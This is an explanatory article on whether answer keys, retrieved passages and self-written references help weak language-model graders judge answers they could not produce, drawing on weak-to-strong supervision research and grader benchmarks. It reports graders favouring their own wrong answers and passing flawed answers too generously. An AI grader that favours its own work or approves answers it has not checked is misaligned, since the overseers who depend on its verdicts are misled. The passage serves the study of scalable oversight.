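# Can background context make up for what a weak AI grader does not know?

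## What is a weak grader, and what help can it be given?

Developers of language models often use one model to mark the answers of another. The marking model, or *grader* (many papers call it a judge or an annotator), reads a question and an answer and gives a verdict, which may be a score, a choice between two answers, or "correct" or "incorrect". A verdict recorded for use in evaluation or training is a *label*. A *weak grader* is less capable than the model whose answers it marks, or has less knowledge of the subject. In *self-judgment*, the grader uses only the question, the answer and its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training. In *context-assisted judgment*, its prompt also includes material on the subject.

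*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) introduced BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions, each taking about an hour to write. In one, Abigail leases phones for her salesforce for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at once, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The question is how the lease affects her financial statements for the year to 31 December 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases.

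Suppose a model answers that the lease runs for more than twelve months, so Abigail must put an asset and a matching liability on her balance sheet. Most of this is correct. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases* requires that treatment for an ordinary lease and defines a short-term lease as one of 12 months or less. But AASB's *Recognition exemptions*, the Australian text of the same standard, lists two exemptions, one for short-term leases and one for leases of low-value assets. The standard gives telephones as an example of low-value assets, and they count as low-value however much the lease matters to the business. A lessee who uses the exemption spreads the payments over the term as an expense. The total of $21,000 comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for nine months. Abigail has paid $3,000, so she accrues the other $4,875.

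A grader has to know that the low-value exemption exists and covers phones in order to mark the balance-sheet answer wrong. A grader that knows only the twelve-month rule will judge the answer careful and correct. One line from the standard's guidance would supply the missing information.

### Why use a weak grader at all?

The usual reason for using a weak grader is to save money. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that expert marking is expensive, hard to scale and not always consistent, while older automatic metrics, which count words shared with a reference text, scale easily but miss the meaning. Language models fall somewhere between the two, but the largest are also expensive. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) give the cost as N × (αB_in + βB), which is the number of answers multiplied by the combined price of reading each prompt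 and writing each verdict. They consider this cost a bottleneck for training above roughly ten thousand answers. Small models run on a single graphics processor and keep the data in-house. By the same formula, giving a grader background material raises the cost, because it lengthens the prompt for every answer. The best of the 16 small graders that Laddha and colleagues tested agreed with a programmatic check on 89.55% of verdicts, but all of them had the correct answer in the prompt, so the test measured how well they compare two answers and gives little evidence of what they know.

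Safety researchers have another reason. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started from the worry that developers steer models by rewarding what human evaluators rate highly, which works only while the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. Nobody can check a million lines of intricate code by reading them. Since models far beyond human ability were not available to experiment on, they moved the whole problem down a level and let a small model stand in for the human and a larger one for the superhuman system. The experiment has three steps:

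1. Train the weak model, by fine-tuning it on questions with known answers.
2. Let it label a fresh set of questions, with the true answers hidden.
3. Train the strong model on those labels, mistakes included.

The researchers then test the strong model against the true answers. If it is more accurate than the model that taught it, they call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which Burns and colleagues observed. The researchers also train a copy of the strong model on true labels and use its accuracy as a ceiling for comparison.

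The hope is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. But the obvious thing for it to learn is to imitate its teacher, errors included. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the analogy is loose. Small models may err differently from people, and human errors may be easier for a future system to imitate than a small model's errors are for today's strong models. Today's strong models were also trained on a great deal of human-level work, which may make their abilities artificially easy to draw out.

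Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still uses this setup, with a weak model of about half a billion parameters standing in for humans and a strong model of four billion. The technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes training the weak teacher and the strong student on separate data. In one baseline, the strong model learns to write critiques that help the weak one.

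The analogy has another gap that matters for specialised subjects. A human supervisor who doesn't know the lease rules can look them up or ask, but the weak model in the plain version of the experiment can do neither. Context-assisted judgment changes only the second step, where the same weak model labels the same answers but is given background context to read.

### Why a label comes out wrong

Whether reading helps depends on what went wrong. In the lease case the grader lacked a fact, and Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe an even clearer example in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow it to determine the cost. Human annotators marked the reply as contradicting its source. A grader that saw only the reply found nothing wrong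 with it in three runs. With the passages in its prompt, the same grader flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A more capable grader might not have done better without the passages. Kumar and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which processing cannot recover a distinction that is missing from the input. The grader can get around this limit only by drawing on its own knowledge, which they consider a partial and unreliable solution.

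Even relevant text may not contain the fact a grader needs. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), graders had to catch references to legal clauses that were no longer in force. One condition showed them the old and new versions of a clause, and another added a line from a record of which clauses had been replaced. Both versions can read like valid law, and only the added line states explicitly which one is no longer in force. However, a simple lookup in that record flags every clause it marks as replaced without using a language model, so it is unclear what the grader adds. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that two models from the same family share knowledge gaps, so a grader may give high marks to the errors that related models tend to make.

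Other wrong labels come from a failure of reasoning. A grader might know all about low-value assets and still pass an answer of $10,500 because it overlooked the stated fact that the lease covered only nine months of 2023. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, includes a manual classification of the errors made by two graders, POLLUX and DeepSeek-R1. A larger share of POLLUX's errors were verdicts that contradicted its own plausible reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 more often failed to recognise that two differently worded answers meant the same thing. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a grader passed an answer that lacked fields its written instructions expressly required. More background would probably not have prevented that error. Context can still shorten the reasoning. A worked solution that ends in $7,875 turns a calculation into a comparison,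 and Krumdick and colleagues suspect that this is why answer keys help as much as they do. But a grader can also get the comparison wrong, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it failed to recognise equivalent answers.

Other labels are "wrong" only because nobody settled what counts as right. The lease question is a mild example. The standard says that a lessee "may elect" to use the exemption, and nothing in the question establishes that Abigail did. An answer that applied the ordinary treatment by choice, with correct figures, would be defensible accounting but would disagree with the key. Three annotators with degrees in financial subjects marked every answer that Krumdick and colleagues collected. They had the key, but were unanimous on only 54% of the answers. The researchers dropped the 13% on which the annotators reached no verdict.

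In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), the marking scheme for Thai bar-exam essays could legitimately be read in two ways. One small OpenAI model put any essay with the right final answer in the upper band, however poor the reasoning. Another marked essays down for omitting the decisive citation even when the final answer was right, and a minority of the human examiners read the scheme the same way. Vague words in a rubric also allow more than one reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI rubric for political bias, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", so the grader has to pick one interpretation and apply it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) questions the usual practice of scoring graders against a single gold label, since several ratings can be correct for many items.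 More background facts won't decide such cases, but a clearer standard may, if someone is able to write one.

A wrong label does not show whether the grader lacked facts or reasoned poorly. The practical test is to give the same grader one more piece of material and see whether its verdict changes. This test can still mislead, because a worked answer both supplies facts and reduces the reasoning the grader has to do.

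### What can go in the prompt

The material comes in several kinds, with different writers. Here is what each could contribute to the lease question.

| Kind of context | Who wrote it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer: an answer to the same question, used as a key | A specialist, or a model | The figures $7,875 and $4,875, and the route to them if the writer shows the working |
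| Source document: the text that settles the matter, or to which the answer had to be faithful | Here, the body that sets the standard | The exemption and the telephone example, somewhere among more than a hundred paragraphs |
| Retrieved passages | Various people; a search system picks the passages | The exemption, if the search finds the right paragraph |
| Generated background | A model, either the grader itself or a stronger one | An explanation of the lease rules, as good as the writer's knowledge of them |
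| Arguments | Usually models, for or against an answer | The point on which the answer stands or falls |
| Rubric: a list of what earns credit | Whoever designs the test, or a model | Whether the ordinary balance-sheet treatment also counts as right |

These kinds of help can overlap. For example, the passages about house extensions were search results for the assistant, but they served as a source document for the grader because the assistant's reply had to be faithful to them. Graders currently get only some of this help. According to Kumar and colleagues, a general-purpose grader gets the question and the reply, and in some set-ups a key or rubric, while graders that check summaries also get the source. Standard templates have no slot for the instructions or company policy that the answering model was supposed to follow.

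A reference answer gives the grader the most information, but it requires that somebody already knows the answer. That is fine for routine testing, but it cannot be assumed when supervising models that know more than any available human. In that setting, the stronger model is the most likely author of any background or argument, so the grader may be learning the subject from the model whose work it grades. Background that the grader writes for itself avoids this conflict of interest, but at best it helps the grader recall facts it already had.

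Reference answers can also be wrong or incomplete. MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, came with references written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. A correct reference can still be too short. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, the grader tended to mark down answers that were more specific than a terse official one. Rubrics have gaps too. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), most disagreements between the grader and humans were about implicit criteria, though these were also the most numerous. Implicit criteria are things a good answer should do even though the user didn't ask for them. Any of these materials may contradict what the grader learned in training, which is called a *knowledge conflict*. The grader then has to choose which to follow.

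### How to score a grader

Suppose a grader marks 100 answers, of which specialists consider 80 right and 20 wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the specialists', which here is (76 + 6) / 100, or 0.82. That is only slightly better than the 0.80 a grader would score by passing everything without reading it.

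*Balanced accuracy* is the average of a grader's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, which removes the advantage of a lopsided set. Here the two accuracies are 76/80 = 0.95 and 6/20 = 0.30, so the balanced accuracy is 0.625. Chance is 0.5, and the grader that passes everything also scores 0.5.

*Cohen's kappa* asks how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The observed agreement, p_o, is 0.82. For chance agreement, p_e, take how often each side says "right" and "wrong": the specialists accept 80% and the grader 90%, so they would agree by luck in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of cases. Then

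κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means full agreement, and negative values are possible. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the grader. With the same error rates, this grader would get 0.25 on a set that was half right and half wrong, so kappas from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. All three measures treat the specialists' verdicts as correct.

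Some researchers instead score graders on how well they detect errors. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the grader finds (6 of 20, or 0.30), and *precision* is the share of its complaints that are justified (6 of 10, or 0.60). *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.40.

None of these figures directly shows whether a grader tends to be too harsh or too generous. The 14 wrong answers the grader passed are *false accepts*, and the 4 right answers it failed are *false rejects*. Graders can err in opposite directions on the same material. Among the errors in *RUMBA* that changed a pass-or-fail verdict, about 64% of POLLUX's were too harsh, while about 77% of DeepSeek-R1's were too generous.

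Most papers call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but they disagree on which is which. For Krumdick and colleagues, "positive" means "correct", so a false positive is a wrong answer that the grader passes. For Kumar and colleagues, "positive" means that the grader reports an error, so a false positive is an error reported in text that has none. A drop in false positives therefore means that the grader passes fewer wrong answers in Krumdick and colleagues' results, but in Kumar and colleagues' results the grader may be missing just as many errors as before.

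## How well can a model grade questions it could not answer itself?

Krumdick and colleagues had the same model answer a set of questions and then grade a range of answers to them, so for every verdict they knew whether the grader could have answered the question itself.

The researchers used the 160 finance questions in BFF-Bench and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting the faulty MT-Bench answer keys. Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. GPT-4o did best on the finance questions, with 68.1% right, and the small Gemma 2 2B did worst, with 35%. Nine analysts at a financial services company did most of the labelling, and the researchers helped with the MT-Bench questions. They marked an answer wrong if it contained even one wrong step. The researchers removed answers without a clear verdict, which left 1,036. From these they also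 built 604 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question.

Five of the six models served as graders. (Gemma 2 2B could not keep to the required output format.) In *single grading* the grader judged one answer as correct or incorrect, and in *pairwise grading* it picked the more correct of two. Each grader worked under three conditions:

- **None:** the grader saw only the question and the answer or answers.
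- **Self:** it also saw its own earlier answer to the question, which nobody had checked.
- **Human:** it also saw a reference answer written by a person.

The grader reasoned in writing before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five runs. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the grader's choice changed with the order. The prompts for the second and third conditions differed only in the reference answer. Both stated that the reference answer is always correct, even when it was the grader's own unchecked attempt.

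### What a key changes

These are the kappas for pairwise grading, from the paper's April 2026 revision.

| Grader | Had it answered the question correctly? | None | Self | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
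| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | No | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Since every pair contains one right and one wrong answer, a grader that picks at random is right half the time. If we ignore ties, GPT-4o's 0.30 means it picked the right answer about 65% of the time on questions it had got wrong. That share fell to about 58% with its own wrong answer as the key and rose to about 92% with the human key.

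The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and wrong answers to them may be somewhat harder to spot. But the human reference raised agreement to 0.83 on the same pairs, so GPT-4o could usually tell the two answers apart when it had a correct answer to compare them with.

Single grading shows the same large effect. On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its kappa was 0.16 with no reference, 0.13 with its own answer as the reference and 0.81 with the human reference, all with wide margins of about ±0.14. The human reference also raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.59 on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, so a grader can know the answer and still grade badly.

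The gain depends on the key being correct, because deliberately falsified keys lowered agreement below the level with no key. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) supports the main result, finding that models that had failed a question could still grade answers to it accurately when they had the reference.

The highest kappas may be slightly inflated, because the human annotators worked from the same reference answers as the graders. Krumdick and colleagues told the annotators to grade as if the reference were correct, even if they noticed an error in it. If a key is wrong, the grader and the annotators will tend to make the same mistake, which will count as agreement. For example, one published key gives a loan-to-value ratio of 33.24%, although its own figures work out at 33.26%. This error is harmless because the guidelines allowed for rounding. A few larger errors would inflate the kappas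 of graders that had the key, but they could not explain a rise from 0.30 to 0.83.

Graders in the experiment also passed, on average, more of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers. This bias was especially large when they had no reference or only their own reference. A human reference reduced it, and *Reference-Guided Verdict* reports no significant bias of this kind when graders had a reference.

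### Does a small grader with a key beat a large one without?

Krumdick and colleagues concluded from these results that a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B can grade better with a human reference than GPT-4o can without one. Their single-grading results support this. Qwen with the human reference reached a kappa of 0.63, against 0.47 for GPT-4o with no reference and 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own answer as the reference. When they repeated the test with a differently worded prompt, they got almost the same figures.

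In pairwise grading, Qwen with the human key did about as well as GPT-4o without it. Qwen had an F1 of 0.85, while GPT-4o had 0.82 with no reference and 0.86 with its own answer. This is probably because pairs are easier. One of the two answers is always wrong, often obviously so, and GPT-4o knew the answer to most of the questions anyway. When both models had the human key, GPT-4o was well ahead, with 0.95 against 0.85. So a key mainly helps a small grader by removing one of its disadvantages, and doesn't make it as good as a large one.

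A more recent test used much stronger models. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, asked 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency is for cells made in a certain way, and computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 experimental records. Six question-answering systems, all built on the model Qwen3-14B, gave 4,530 answers, of which only 20.4% were right. The graders were Claude Opus 5.5 and two small models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B.

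| Grader | Key in the prompt? | Kappa | Verdicts that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.982 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.557 | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.673 | 88.4% | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 0.087 | 55.2% | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.621 | 85.0% | 17.0% | 7.3% |
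| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.112 | 49.2% | 58.0% | 22.4% |

By kappa, both small models with the key beat Opus without it, but the comparison between Qwen3-8B and Opus depends on the measure. Their accuracy is almost the same, at 85.0% and 84.9%. Qwen3-8B has clearly higher balanced accuracy, 0.88 to 0.79, because it rejects far fewer right answers. But it also accepts more wrong ones, which makes it slightly worse for choosing which answers to keep, for instance to train another model. Since most of the answers in this test were wrong, about 58% of the ones Qwen3-8B passed would be right, against about 62% for Opus.

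These questions are also an extreme case, because no model could be expected to remember the median of hundreds of device records. A grader without the answer key therefore had little relevant knowledge. The small graders' results without the key are still alarming. One of the six systems answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time, yet Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B both ranked it the best. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Qwen3-14B had also written those answers, so when grading it lacked the same facts it had lacked when answering.

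Han and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well each grader ranked the systems. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Opus scored 1.00 with the key and 0.73 without it. Without the key, Qwen3-14B scored 0.07 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.20, so their rankings were close to useless.

### Writing an answer first

When there is no human key, the grader can work out its own answer and use that as the key. In the pairwise table above, this raised kappa for all five graders on questions they could answer. On questions they couldn't answer, it lowered kappa for four graders and left the fifth unchanged. Many of the differences are within the margins of error, but their direction is consistent.

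Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, studied the same idea on a larger scale. Eleven graders marked three weaker models' answers to 100 questions in each of 21 sets of tasks. Like Krumdick and colleagues, they split the results by whether the grader had answered the question correctly. On MMLU Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 0.89 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.33 on the others. The other ten graders also had higher F1 on questions they had answered correctly.

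Lin and colleagues found that much of the F1 gap between questions a grader can answer and questions it cannot has a cause other than the grader's knowledge. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a model can only grade what it knows. Their F1 treats "correct" as the class to detect, so it tends to be high when most of the answers are correct. Questions that the grader can answer are often easy ones, which the weaker models also get right. Every grader also passed too many answers. On MMLU Pro, the share they passed was 11 to 22 percentage points above the share that were right. A grader that passes nearly everything will do well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones, regardless of what it knows.

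To separate the two effects, they used a partial correlation. For each question, let G be 1 if the grader answered it correctly and 0 if not. Let J be 1 if the grader's verdict was right, and A be 1 if the answer it was grading was right. The ordinary correlations between these are r_GJ, r_GA and r_JA. Then

r_GJ|A = (r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

measures how far knowing the answer goes with grading well, after removing the (linear) influence of whether the graded answer was right. In the main results, which cover eleven graders on three datasets, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5.

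The weak correlation in Lin and colleagues' data need not contradict Krumdick and colleagues, who found that knowledge mattered a great deal. A bias towards "correct" can't produce the gap in the pairwise table, because each of Krumdick and colleagues' pairs contains one right and one wrong answer. The weak correlation seems to arise because graders often fail to use what they know. On MMLU Pro, even strong models such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% when grading wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

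When the prompt included the grader's own answer, the grader's verdict followed that answer much more closely, which is good only if the answer is right. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values were above 0.5. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary step-by-step grading once the grader could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

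A simple model shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose the grader always trusts its own answer and always compares correctly. If its own answer is right, its verdict will be right. If its own answer is wrong, it will reject every right answer, and it will accept a wrong answer only when that answer happens to match its own. So

accuracy = p + (1 − p) · w · (1 − s)

where p is the share of questions the grader can answer, w is how often the graded answer is wrong on the questions the grader misses, and s is the share of those wrong answers that match the grader's own mistake. Take w = 0.6 and s = 0.3, which are invented numbers. A grader that can answer 70% of the questions will then reach an accuracy of 0.83, and one that can answer 30% will reach 0.59. If both would have scored 0.70 without writing an answer first, the method helps the first grader and harms the second, and the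 break-even point is p ≈ 0.48. The more often the grader and the answering model make the same mistakes, the higher that point gets.

The second term in the formula is luck, where the grader rejects a wrong answer because it differs from a wrong key. This can't happen in pairwise grading, because the grader has to choose one of the two answers, and a wrong key may match the wrong answer but can never match the right one. This is probably why the harm is easier to see in Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise grading than in their single grading, where the grader's own answer had no consistent effect.

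In the lease case, a grader that knows only the twelve-month rule will give the balance-sheet answer itself. It will then fail an answer of $7,875 because that differs from its own, and pass an answer that makes the same mistake.

The prompt's wording may also matter. Krumdick and colleagues' prompt presented the grader's own answer as always correct. Lin and colleagues used a prompt that asked the grader to solve the question again and compare the result with both the reference and the answer under review. That gives a grader some chance to notice a slip in its first attempt, but it won't help if the grader doesn't know the rule.

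### Can a grader write its own background?

The grader could also write something other than an answer, such as a page on how lease accounting works. Whatever it writes has the same limit. Let T be whether the answer being graded is right, X the question and the answer, and K everything the model learned in training. The background B that the model writes depends only on X, K and chance. So once X and K are fixed, B carries no further information about T, which in the notation of information theory is

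I(T; B | X, K) = 0.

The data-processing inequality applies here too, with the model's own knowledge counted as part of the input. A model that never learned about the low-value exemption can't discover it by writing an essay about leases, except by a lucky guess, and it couldn't verify the guess.

But the equation describes what a perfect reasoner could do with X and K. Real graders use only part of K when they give a verdict, as the 60% score on MMLU Pro suggests. A grader that marks the balance-sheet answer as correct might still readily name the low-value exemption if asked to list the exemptions in IFRS 16. Writing the background would then help, because it would put a fact the model already knew into the text it reads while grading.

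Direct tests of this are hard to find. Most published experiments have the grader write an answer or some reasoning rather than an explanation of the subject. The closest is RevisEval, a method by Zhang, Wang and colleagues in which a model adapts the answer under review into a reference, and the grader then compares the two. The reference will resemble the answer in style and structure, which should make them easier to compare. But it may also keep the answer's factual mistakes, since a model is unlikely to correct a mistake it doesn't recognise.

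A grader that reasons step by step before giving its verdict is also writing its own background, and the evidence that this helps is mixed. On JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of more than 70,000 test items with human judgments, asking graders to reason step by step did not reliably improve their agreement with people (Bavaresco, 2025). But the items cover a wide range of judgments, and for many of them a missing fact may not be the main difficulty.

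### Isn't checking easier than answering?

A general argument against this pessimism is that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Anyone with a calculator can check that two large numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding those two numbers took a computer months. If most questions were like this, a weak grader could supervise a much stronger model without help.

For some tasks, a model can grade questions it could not answer itself. One of the faulty MT-Bench keys gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero, because of a sign error in the formula. A grader can reject this without calculating the area. An area of zero would mean that the three points lie on one line, but the line through (0, 0) and (3, 3) clearly does not pass through (−1, 1). Similarly, a grader can use the dates in the lease question to reject $10,500, a full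 year's cost, as Abigail's expense for 2023.

In both cases the question and answer contain everything needed for the check, apart from some general reasoning. The same is true of many problems in mathematics and logic, and of code when the grader can run it. But the argument fails when checking an answer requires the same fact as producing it. The balance-sheet answer to the lease question and the answer of $7,875 are both internally consistent, and nothing in either shows that the exemption exists.

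The solar-cell results show the same limit in a much stronger model. On questions that compared two materials or asked about a trend over several years, Opus 5.5 did no better than chance without the key, with kappas of at most 0.09. With the key it reached 0.90 and 0.92. Its errors also varied across the six systems. It accepted only 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched the text of papers, but 46.6% of those from a system that queried the database. Han and colleagues suggest that statements derived from a database query are particularly hard to fault without a reference. A precise figure looks the same whether or not the query behind it was right. Better reasoning lets a grader check more answers by working them out, but it can't work out the median of several hundred records by reasoning alone.

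Krumdick and colleagues' results give limited support to the view that a model can grade questions it could not answer itself. Without a reference answer, four of the five graders did better than chance on pairs they couldn't answer, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.39. A wrong answer sometimes contains a contradiction or an arithmetic slip that a grader can notice without knowing the solution. This advantage was fairly small on finance questions and would probably be larger in mathematics.

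Graders also often skip checks they could do. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. The same 14 models then judged whether the feedback was valid. Most approved almost all of it, including the invalid feedback. A high Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons between models, did not predict good checking.

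Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested graders in three languages and also found that they tended to give credit for wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding the reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human labels on part of the data showed that most of the changes were improvements. The 85% is the most extreme case, so it is a poor guide to how a typical grader behaves. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a grader on a sample with references before relying on it without them.

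*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) covers graders that give a score instead of a verdict. Twelve graders rated answers to 5,000 prompts. The scores varied from one run to the next and bunched near the top of the scale, apparently because most answers look good when a grader sees them one at a time. This may also explain the other results. Modern models write fluent, well-organised answers even when they are wrong, so a grader without a specific reason to object will usually approve.

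Dorner et al. (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, studied the use of a small number of expert labels to correct a grader's known bias. They found that when a new model may be better than the grader, the grader's help is worth at most a doubling of the expert labels. With 500 expert labels, adding any number of the grader's verdicts could make the estimate of the model's accuracy about as good as 1,000 expert labels would, but no better. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

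### Agreement with experts in medicine and law

Benchmarks like BFF-Bench have answer keys designed to be unambiguous. Correct answers are less clear-cut in professional work, where several groups have compared graders with experts.

In *ECG-LLM*, Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) tested language models on electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. A grader marked the models' answers to 417 questions from a set that an expert had checked and corrected. A human expert then re-marked a random sample of the answers and agreed with the grader on 80% of them. The expert confirmed every answer that the grader had passed, but judged that nearly half of the answers it had failed were correct. These figures imply that the grader failed about 40% of the sample, while the expert would have failed only about 20%.

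*Beyond Case Law*, the benchmark of questions about statutes, shows a similar pattern. The grader had the official answers and agreed with human raters on 88.3% of cases (a kappa of about 0.74). False rejects made up 10.8% of all cases and false accepts only 0.9%. Either of these graders would be very useful for filtering out bad answers, but misleading as a measure of how good a model is, because it would make the model look considerably worse than it is. The human raters in *Beyond Case Law* also had the official answers, along with the relevant legal documents. They were two of the researchers, who considered legal expertise unnecessary under those conditions, and they agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88). A good answer key seems to replace some expertise for people as well as for models.

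Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. The models did well on the multiple-choice part, but none passed the other part, which gives candidates two hours to write a judgment on a given case. The researchers also had language models grade the judgments, and the results often differed from those of the official examining committee. Only three models sat the exam, so the comparison rests on few scripts. Still, the researchers point out that being right on average is not good enough in law, where every decision has to be correct.

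*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, reports a more favourable result. Scores from four AI graders, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closely followed experts' scores in both English and German. GPT-4o was the most generous grader, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stricter. The two findings are compatible, because a law-exam answer is usually narrower than a complete judgment and because *LEXam* measured correlation. A grader that ranks answers in the same order as an expert but gives them all too many marks would correlate highly with the expert and still pass candidates whom the expert fails.

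In *LEXam*, the largest gaps between the graders and the experts came on answers where the human scores also differed most. Such differences between human scores can be large. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the study of Thai bar-exam marking, three human examiners gave the same essay 1, 7 and 8 marks, while three language models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The models were all close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but each differed from every individual examiner by at least one mark. One examiner gave 1 mark because the essay never cited section 1023/1, which contains the good-faith exception that decided the case. All three models also noticed the missing citation but treated it as a minor fault.

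## Does looking things up make a weak grader more accurate?

Most answers that need grading come without an answer key. A grader could look up a missing fact if it is on a public web page, but it may fail to find the right page or misread it.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The simplest search-assisted grader sends the question to a search engine and reads the first few results before grading the answer. This method suits short answers that contain a single fact. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) for long answers. It splits an answer into single claims and looks up each one.

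In an invented medical question, a 70-year-old woman takes Glucophage for type 2 diabetes. Her eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 28. Can she stay on the drug? A model answers that Glucophage is a brand of metformin, that metformin is a standard drug for type 2 diabetes, and that people with moderately reduced kidney function may need a lower dose. It concludes that she can stay on it at a lower dose.

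Everything before the conclusion is true. The conclusion is wrong, because the US prescribing information rules out metformin when the eGFR is below 30.

| Step | In this case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the answer into single claims | Four claims: the brand name, the standard drug, the lower dose for some patients and the advice to this patient | The grader leaves out the advice because it does not look like a fact |
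| 2. Make each claim self-contained | "She can stay on it" becomes "A woman of 70 with an eGFR of 28 can stay on metformin at a lower dose" | The new wording loses the figure 28, and what remains is true of many patients |
| 3. Search | The grader looks for metformin and low eGFR | The results cover side effects, or older guidance that used a different kidney test |
| 4. Judge each claim against the results | A page gives 30 as the cut-off, so the grader rejects the advice | The grader finds advice to lower the dose at an eGFR of 30 to 45 and takes it as support |
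| 5. Combine the verdicts | The advice was the point of the question, so the answer fails | The grader counts three supported claims out of four and passes the answer |

The mistake is in the claim about this patient, and no web page mentions her. The grader itself has to keep the figure 28 through every step and compare it with the cut-off.

### What search adds to a good prompt

Findeis, Weers and colleagues, from the University of Cambridge and Apple, built a grader of this kind in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). It picks the better of two answers. A language model first answers set questions about each text, such as whether it might benefit from running code. Depending on the replies, the grader uses one or more of three tools, or leaves the decision to an ordinary grader if no tool seems useful. The fact-checker follows the SAFE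 steps, with up to three web searches per claim, but leaves out SAFE's check on whether each claim is relevant to the question. The other two tools run code and check calculations. A language model then reads all the results and chooses an answer.

Strong graders already scored close to 100% on parts of the existing tests, so the researchers made three harder sets of pairs:

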